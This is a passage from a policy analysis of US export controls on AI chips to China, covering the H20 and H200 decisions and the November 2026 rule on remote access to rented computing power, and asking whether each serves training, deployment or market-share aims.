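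Part of his evidence weakens the case for a ban. He writes that a chip one generation old may deliver 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one, and that China has large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s. A ban on the H20 would leave all of these in use. He argues that Washington should still act before the stock grows, because export controls take one or two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference because old chips stay useful. That delay is a good reason to act early, but it also means a ban would achieve little at first.

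The Institute's legal argument relied on the supercomputer control. It calculated that, to stay within the law, the buyers would have to spread their chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s in each, which would make little commercial sense. The Institute seems to have used the H20's speed in TF32, a reduced-precision format that Nvidia stores in 32 bits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 4,500 chips per site and the buyers would need about 290 sites, which is hardly more plausible.

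The Institute's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is less convincing. Tencent had reported using H20s, possibly to train its model Hunyuan-Large, and the Institute calculated that a cluster small enough to be legal would have needed at least four months to train the model. But by the Institute's own account, DeepSeek took four months to train V3, so that estimate doesn't show that Tencent's cluster was too large.

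The Institute also argued that because Nvidia could sell every chip it made, each H20 for China took up factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American or allied buyer. For the longer term, it proposed that BIS control inference chips either by restricting any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that was already controlled when sold separately, or by adding memory bandwidth to its thresholds.

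### The licence requirement of April 2025

The government had already acted when the Institute published its case. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that officials had told it on 9 April about the new requirement. On 14 April they told it that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. According to the same report, the Institute made its argument on 15 April, the day of Nvidia's disclosure. The published paper therefore cannot have prompted the decision, though its authors may have spoken to officials earlier.

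Officials defined the restricted chips by bandwidth rather than computing power. According to Nvidia, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS had never before limited a processor's memory bandwidth, and one would expect officials worried about deployment to choose this measure. But they might have chosen the same measures for any other reason, because the H20's computing power was below every threshold and its memory and links to other chips set it apart from weaker products.

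The stated reason, as in 2022, was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. This reason fits the chosen metrics poorly, because BIS's definition of a supercomputer includes neither kind of bandwidth.

The supercomputer rule lets BIS impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter, without first writing a new regulation. The Institute had recommended such a letter as the quickest way to stop the shipments. A government that wanted to restrict Chinese inference immediately would probably have cited supercomputers too, so the stated reason is better evidence of the legal authority officials used than of what worried them.

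Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April. It also took a $4.5 billion charge because the restriction left it with stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

### The reversal of summer 2025

In July 2025 the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China after all. Fortune (2025) describes the change as part of a truce in the US-China trade war. In August Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Neither the trade concession nor the revenue share concerns what the chip can compute, and both may have mattered more than officials' arguments about technology.

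Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also put the market-share rationale bluntly, saying that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. He did not explain why the supercomputer risk, which had prompted a ban three months earlier, no longer justified one. His ranking of the chip was based on general quality, and he ignored the inference performance that had worried the Institute and Somala.

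The White House published its AI Action Plan in the same month. The plan called for exporting complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to all countries willing to join an American alliance, and warned that these countries would otherwise turn to rivals. It also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of both strategic competition and national security, without distinguishing training from inference. Together, these passages support selling to allies and withholding from China, so the plan supports the H20 decision only indirectly.

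Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift, an online summary of its earnings call. The summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. Those sales amount to about 4,000 chips at the roughly $12,000 per chip implied by the Institute's figures.

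### The market-share rationale

Officials made the market-share case more fully when they extended the policy to the H200. A group in the administration led by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Trump likewise said the sales would reduce demand for chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. A White House spokesperson told Reuters the administration wanted to ensure "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising on national security.

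The argument starts with CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform for which most AI developers write their programs. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code, which a company with plenty of Nvidia chips has little reason to do. A company that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to switch, and once it has switched, it may not come back even if Washington later lifts the ban. Its engineers also find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which improves the software for later customers.

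Another justification was commercial. Each chip Nvidia sells in China may be a sale lost to Huawei, leaving Huawei with less revenue to spend on research and new factories, and Nvidia with more. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He had an obvious interest in the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Defenders also stress that the United States still withholds its best chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had moved from outright denial to "managed access", which they hoped would slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

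This rationale is also about deployment, because a supplier's market share depends largely on the chips that run models. A few dozen companies train frontier models, but banks, hospitals and software companies everywhere run them. As running models becomes a larger part of the world's AI, it matters more whose chips they run on. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a good model and tunes its software for Huawei's chips, anyone who wants to run the model cheaply, whether in China, Malaysia or Brazil, has a reason to buy from Huawei.

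Supporters of the deployment rationale therefore argue that an additional Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre lets a rival run more AI, while supporters of the market-share rationale argue that it may replace a Huawei chip and keep a customer for Nvidia. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese buyers would otherwise have obtained a comparable Chinese chip.

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress reported that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have enough stockpiled parts for only about a million of them. It expected demand to far exceed supply. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take no customers from it in the short run and add to China's total supply. The argument that exports hold Huawei back by taking market share then depends on a longer-run claim, that the prospect of scarce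 Nvidia chips would persuade investors and the Chinese state to build more chip factories. But the state has strong reasons to build them whatever Nvidia sells, because the US government has changed its export policy several times.

### The H200 decision of December 2025

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. He said that 25% would go to the United States (Roll Call, 2026) and that the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff). These economic reasons would apply to almost any export.

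BIS formalized the change in January. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, as saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and that export controls should evolve with technology. The second remark is close to the sliding-scale approach that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022. The H200 was already one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips when Trump approved it.

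BIS gave a different reason in the preamble to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The preamble barely mentions market share. BIS wrote that it had to act to ensure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and referred to the need to maintain technological superiority. It did not explain how selling better chips to a competitor serves those aims. Kessler's remark about the ecosystem suggests one explanation, but BIS did not state it in the rule.

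To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares these ceilings with the manufacturers' specifications.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
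| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit existing products. AMD's chip is less than 1% below the TPP limit. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new product to fit just under the ceiling, as it did with the H20. The policy also covers weaker chips such as the H100. In December it had seemed that Nvidia might be allowed to sell the H200 while the older H100 stayed under a presumption of denial.

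A second limit caps the total computing power of a product that a company exports to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped of that product to customers in the United States since sales began. If Nvidia had sold 1.8 million H200s for American use, it could apply to send up to 900,000 to China. The limit does not shrink when American data centres retire their H200s.

BIS says that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing power from overtaking the "capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This sentence and the volume cap brought BIS closer to the deployment rationale than its earlier chip rules for China had. BIS considered each country's total computing power, and it limited both the number of chips and their memory bandwidth. But it never mentioned AI agents or users, and a government that mainly wanted to keep Chinese deployment low would be unlikely to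 have set the cap as high as half of American sales.

Applicants must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This requirement answers the Institute's earlier objection to the H20 about supply. It may be hard to meet because Nvidia told Chinese clients in December that it would add H200 production capacity, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), and TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines.

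The conditions on users still address military use. Exporters must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes and that no military or military-intelligence user will have remote access to them. Buyers must have procedures to screen their own customers. A company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application. In a passage on cloud services, BIS treats "AI model training and inference" alike, so a Chinese company could get a licence for either purpose. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

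BIS did not discuss the supercomputer risk for the H200, although about 1,500 of the chips would reach the 64-bit threshold. In April 2025 it had cited this risk against the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power. The omission suggests that the risk had never been the deciding factor, or that other aims now outweighed it.

An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before export. BIS presents this as a check on the chips' specifications. Because of this requirement, chips made in Taiwan would travel to China through the United States, where the government can collect a 25% import tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the import tariff serves as a substitute for an export tax. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, describes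 collecting the tariff as the purpose of this route.

### Objections to the H200 sales

Opponents of the sales mostly returned to the military-use and training rationales. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January that the policy was a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" in an interview quoted by Asia Financial. A week after the hearing, the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for exports of certain chips. Members of both parties backed the bill, though the White House opposed it.

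Reuters found some support for the military concern. In Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), it reports that a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers found that elite universities, data-centre companies and organisations linked to the Chinese military had tried to get H200s on the grey market. The licence conditions exclude military users, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce them inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies.

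In the same memo, Tang and Tran cite an estimate by unnamed researchers that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. They do not show the calculation. The H200 figure is plausible if Nvidia had sold nearly two million of the chips in the United States. The comparison implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 comparable chips, which is close to Huawei's plan for 2025. According to Somala, Huawei intended to make 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 of the weaker 910B that year. If the estimate is right, sales up to the limit would have roughly tripled the number of such chips China could add in a year.

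It is also possible to compare a million H200s with the H20 order that the government had blocked in 2025.

| | 1.3 million H20s | 1 million H200s | Matters most for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power, in H100s | about 194,000 | 1 million | training, long prompts and large batches |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | about 1.55 million | about 1.43 million | generating text in small batches |
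| Total memory | 125 million GB | 141 million GB | long texts and many simultaneous users |

The H200s that the administration permitted would provide about five times as much training capacity as the large order of inference chips it had blocked, but slightly less capacity for small-batch inference. Neither the training rationale nor the deployment rationale easily explains both decisions. They make more sense if the administration's priority had changed to market share, revenue or trade relations.

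Tang and Tran also argue that the policy fails by its supporters' own standard. Beijing was reportedly tying imports to purchases of domestic chips in a 70 to 30 ratio, and had told companies to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary. Chinese companies could then use the H200s as a stopgap, training better models while Huawei expanded. By 13 January, the day BIS released the rule, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting the American strategy, according to a headline note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

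China's reaction is mixed evidence about the market-share rationale. Beijing restricted imports that its companies wanted, so it evidently agreed with Sacks and Lutnick that dependence on Nvidia would weaken Chinese chipmakers. But the policy works only if Beijing cooperates, and it is unlikely to succeed now that American officials have announced that its purpose is to make China dependent.

Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies wanted the H200 for training because domestic chips could not match it, but that domestic chips were more suitable for inference. If Nvidia supplies the training clusters and Huawei supplies everything else, American chips will help China build better models while Chinese chips take most of the market for running them. That would serve neither the training rationale nor the market-share rationale. It would not limit deployment either, because every H200 used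 for training frees a Chinese chip to serve users.

Supporters of the sales could reply that dependence matters most in training, since engineers who develop a model on Nvidia's software will find it easiest to run the model there too. This is a reasonable point for small companies, but the largest Chinese companies can afford to adapt a finished model to different chips, and Beijing gives them a strong reason to do it.

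### How many chips reached China?

For months, the dispute was over chips that had not been delivered. Nvidia had hoped to send China 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that on 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. By May the department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

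On 14 July, Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The approvals were much larger, at roughly $10 billion in licences according to Legis1, a little-known site that covers Congress. Engadget mentions a limit of 75,000 chips, which must apply to each buyer, because otherwise $10 billion would come to more than $130,000 per chip.

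Kessler used the small number to play down national security concerns. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, replied that even limited sales would help the Chinese military and AI industry by closing a gap in quality between Chinese and American chips. This argument is fair for training, since a single cluster of 10,000 good chips can produce a strong model, but weak for deployment, where the effect depends on the total number of chips.

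Deliveries increased after the hearing. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products of the Hopper generation in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 belongs to that generation, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) warns that Nvidia did not disclose its share of the total. A server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 in mainland China a year earlier. If all the revenue came from H200s at that price, it would correspond to about 64,000 chips:

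$2.4 billion ÷ ($300,000 ÷ 8) = 64,000

Nvidia's own price was probably lower, since the server price includes other parts and the dealer's margin, so the number could be somewhat higher. It fits a November 2026 Reuters report, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, in which one source says several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

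Two other sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That is several times as many as Nvidia's revenue suggests it sold in the October quarter. If the company had already counted them all as sold that quarter, it would have received only about $4,000 for each. Perhaps it had not yet recorded the sales, or the sources' figure is too high. If the figure is right, Beijing had become a greater obstacle to the chips than Washington.

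Chinese officials, meanwhile, distinguished training from inference more clearly than American officials did. In July, they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that the companies could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

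On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why, and Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast. Chinese companies still wanted American chips, though. Reuters had reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than twice the value of the H20 order of 2025. Nvidia's recent cards of this type have lacked the fast links that large training runs need, so the buyers probably want them mostly for inference.

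## Which rationale does the November 2026 rule on rented computing power serve?

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. Officials defended the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions, and again stressed military and intelligence uses of AI. They mentioned both training and running models. The rule restricts both, but if BIS enforces it, it will probably affect Chinese developers' training most, because their rented chips sit in unusually large clusters.

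### How the gap arose

In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results of the computation.

The 2023 rule already stopped Chinese companies from freely buying advanced chips for their subsidiaries abroad, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But it covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not say whether this included chips that a Malaysian company owned and a Chinese company rented. Market participants assumed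 the rule did not cover them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, although smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China.

When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it left ordinary rental alone but warned companies about its use to train AI models for Chinese companies. Mondaq reports that if a cloud provider was going to do such training, its chip supplier had to treat this as a "red flag", a sign that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could add a foreign company that did the training to its Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

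Analysts had been asking for a broader rule for about a year. BIS issued it while the Commerce Department was under pressure over what ChinaTalk calls "a diversion and espionage scandal" at Nvidia.

### What needs a licence

Exporters now need a licence to send listed AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre if they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to about 758 of them:

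12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

By the National Law Review's count, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to exceed it, or five racks of 72 Blackwell processors.

BIS adds up what these customers can use at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which WilmerHale describes as separate facilities that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked facilities.

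The rule also covers tenants that act for Chinese companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), exporters need a licence when anyone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for a company from a listed country. If a Singaporean firm rents 5,000 H100s and builds a model on them for a client in Shenzhen, the rule treats the client as if it had rented the chips itself.

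To enforce this, BIS makes chip sellers investigate their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its tenants, including who owns them, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. The export regulations treat a seller as knowing of a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation.

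If a data centre takes on Chinese tenants after it has received its chips, the owner or operator has to get the licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Operators that were already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres.

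The text of the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. So a Chinese company could still rent a cluster in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

BIS will review applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year. ChinaTalk notes that the agency has not said what factors it will consider. The rule could therefore block nearly all large rentals or add only modest paperwork, depending on how officials apply it.

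BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of the chips' purpose or quantity. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The agency also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

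The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the chips they design. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times found that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

Finally, BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule, which it had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement, the exception for small orders and the control on model weights. Without the control on weights, American policy relies more on chip controls, as the deployment argument recommends. But BIS had announced the repeal 18 months earlier for other reasons.

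### The dispute over BIS's authority

The rule is hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had supported a bill to settle the question, the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that officials once thought they needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

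BIS maintains that, technically, it still regulates chips. When a data centre starts to serve Chinese tenants above the threshold, BIS treats the chips' change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

BIS also claimed that the 2023 rule had already covered some rentals. On this reading, exporters have always needed a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS told companies in breach of this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

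The older 50% test and the new threshold cover different arrangements. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 40,000 of them to Chinese companies passes the 50% test but is far above the new threshold. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a single Chinese company fails the 50% test but is below the new threshold.

### What BIS gave as its reasons

In the rule's summary, BIS says the new restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (An executive order has made "SI" the official term for all AI, so it covers more than superhuman systems.) The summary does not mention running models.

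BIS gives a broader rationale in the preamble. It says the rule prevents the use of computing power that companies could devote to "training or running" advanced models, and that such models could support military and intelligence work. Its examples are improving weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

As in 2022, most of these dangers arise when somebody uses a finished model. An intelligence service that wants to flood social media with false stories has to run a model many times, and one that looks for weaknesses in foreign computer networks may have to run it for days. The preamble mentions running models as well as training them, but it does not mention limiting how many users or agents China could serve.

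The press release justifies the rule by the need to treat rented chips like shipped ones, and mentions neither training nor deployment. In the rule, BIS likewise calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". If a company needs a licence to own 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the same company rent them there without one. This is a good argument for consistency, but it relies on whatever reasons justified the earlier controls. Whether someone thinks the ban on buying chips should slow training or limit deployment, they will think the same about a ban on renting them.

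BIS also says in the release that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". This is the market-share rationale, but the rule works against it in this case. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still depends on Nvidia's software, and the provider can cut off access at any time. By that logic, renting chips to Chinese developers is safer than selling H200s to China, and the government already permits those sales.

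Congressional support for the rule was equally general. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That lead could mean better models, wider use of them or both.

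### What the threshold and the exemption imply

Nobody could train a frontier model on 758 H100s in a reasonable time. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 10.6 years

Even the illustrative model of 70 billion weights would take about eight months to train. DeepSeek used roughly 2,000 H800s for V3's final run, more than twice the new limit. The diffusion rule, which BIS designed around training, let a buyer import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is also more than twice the new limit.

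The threshold is much more restrictive for a company that wants to serve customers. At the earlier figure of 20 agents per chip, 758 H100s could run about 15,000 agents at once, which is a useful service but small for a country of China's size. The chips would draw about one megawatt, including cooling, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. ChinaTalk notes that the limit is low enough to cover large inference deployments.

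This does not show that officials chose the limit with inference in mind. They may have left a wide margin to prevent anyone from combining several small rentals into a training cluster. A low limit also covers companies that use rented chips for experiments and post-training, which take fewer chips than pre-training.

The way BIS counts chips leaves somewhat more room for scattered inference than for concentrated training. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of 100 unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the threshold. Those 70,000 chips would be of little use for a single training run but could run separate copies of a finished model. In practice, the company would have to find 100 willing providers, and BIS might decide the sites were linked if software distributed customers' requests among them. In the five countries with their own licence requirement,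 providers from outside the United States would also need BIS's approval for any new chips, however few.

BIS measured access in TPP and again left out memory bandwidth. The rule covers only chips on BIS's control list, and the H20 falls below that list's thresholds. Providers can therefore apparently rent out any number of H20s, which again fits poorly with an aim of limiting Chinese inference.

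The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is the clearest sign of the rule's purpose. These systems choose the next video on TikTok or the products a shopper sees first. The definition quoted by WilmerHale covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement. BIS exempted recommender systems because, it says, they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other AI.

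The BIS rule's licence requirement depends on the kind of AI, not on whether the renter is training or running it. ByteDance can rent 50,000 H100s without a licence to train a recommender system and run it for hundreds of millions of users. It needs a licence to rent the same chips for a chatbot, even if it only wants to run the chatbot and not train it.

The exemption for recommender systems is hard to reconcile with a broad deployment rationale. They are among the most profitable uses of AI, so a government that wanted to hold back the Chinese economy by limiting its computing power would have had good reason to restrict them. The exemption fits a narrower concern about general-purpose models, which people can turn to military uses more easily than a ranking program. But BIS did restrict the deployment of those models, even for harmless uses such as a shopping assistant that writes its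 own answers.

The exemption may also leave a large gap in practice. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest relevant sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the newsletter that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Ranking videos and generating text use the same chips, so a landlord in Johor cannot easily tell which one its tenant is doing.

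ByteDance could move its recommender systems to Malaysia and use the chips this freed in China for chatbots. It could then run more generative AI in total without lying or making a prohibited rental. How far it could do this depends on the quality of the chips in China and whether they are in clusters large enough for the work.

### How much computing power does China rent?

In its analysis of the rule, ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power for AI in November 2026. The figure is uncertain, since the newsletter had put the share at more than a third in April, before it built a new model of the Chinese supply. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips supply a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using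 at the end of 2025.

These shares imply that China had the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s suitable for frontier training and about 6 million in all, provided that nearly all the rented chips are in large clusters:

1.2 million ÷ ⅓ = 3.6 million

1.2 million ÷ ⅕ = 6 million

If the rule stopped all renting, China would lose a third of its capacity for frontier training but only a fifth of its total capacity, which is a closer measure of deployment. Rented chips matter more for training because companies that rent out chips in Malaysia can buy the newest American ones and build large clusters with them, while Chinese factories supply weaker chips that are used in smaller clusters.

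Chinese companies could decide how to absorb the loss of rented computing power. If they moved their best remaining clusters from serving customers to training, their next models might be only slightly late, but their services would become slower or more expensive.

There is some indirect evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on chips they could not legally buy. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The developers must have rented these chips or obtained them from smugglers, and the analysis cannot show which. Only renting had previously seemed legal, and the new rule would have required a licence for it.

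The rented capacity is concentrated in a few places, which should make the largest rentals easy for BIS to find. By ChinaTalk's count of data from the research group Epoch AI, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power at tracked sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Sites in Johor and Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns but before BIS published the rule.

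ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy chips for their own data centres abroad. The House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November that they had applied for 1.12 million H200s to install in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The purchases would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were renting in total. BIS returned the applications without deciding them, so they show how many chips the companies wanted but give little evidence of which use officials feared.

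The rented capacity is modest by American standards. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that the largest Chinese technology companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. American data centres were expected to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### How long a delay?

ChinaTalk measures the effect of the rule by how many months later China will reach a given amount of computing power than it would have without the rule. A three-month delay, for example, means that Chinese companies have in June the computing power they would otherwise have had in March. The newsletter counts only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, because frontier training needs large clusters.

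In the model, every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The main uncertainty is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. That amount depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how many chips leak through intermediaries.

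The three factors can be combined in a rough example. Suppose that the rule covers 95% of rented capacity, that BIS licenses 30% of it, and that 20% of what BIS refuses reaches Chinese companies anyway. The rule then stops 53%, which would mean a delay of between five and six months:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.53

If BIS licensed 80% instead, the rule would stop only 15%, and the delay would be less than two months. These inputs are invented, except that ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the large rentals it can see.

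Leakage is a serious possibility. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and was once due to rent space in one of the Johor data centres. The additional questions BIS now asks give a company that already hides its Chinese customers from Nvidia no reason to stop, although they do give Nvidia and other sellers more reason to insist on answers.

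ChinaTalk warns that a delay in computing power would delay model quality by less, because Chinese developers can learn from published American work, train their models on the output of American ones, or steal weights. It adds that companies still need computing power to deploy a copied model at scale. This is the deployment argument, but ChinaTalk's estimate, given in months of delay, does not measure deployment. The calculation leaves out small clusters, which can serve customers well, and does not estimate how many users or agents China would lose.

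### A return to the training rationale?

BIS's statements about rented chips dealt mainly with training from 2023 to May 2025, but the H200 rule of January 2026 and the preamble to the November 2026 rule also cover running models. BIS had never made the scale of Chinese deployment its main reason for controlling rentals, so it had no official deployment rationale to move back from.

However, the rule emphasizes training more than the H20 and H200 decisions did. Officials had defended those sales largely by citing market share and American jobs. In November, BIS again said it wanted to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, and it said so in the rule's summary, which most readers see first. As in 2022 and 2023, it presented military and intelligence uses as the danger.

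## What does the move from training to deployment concede?

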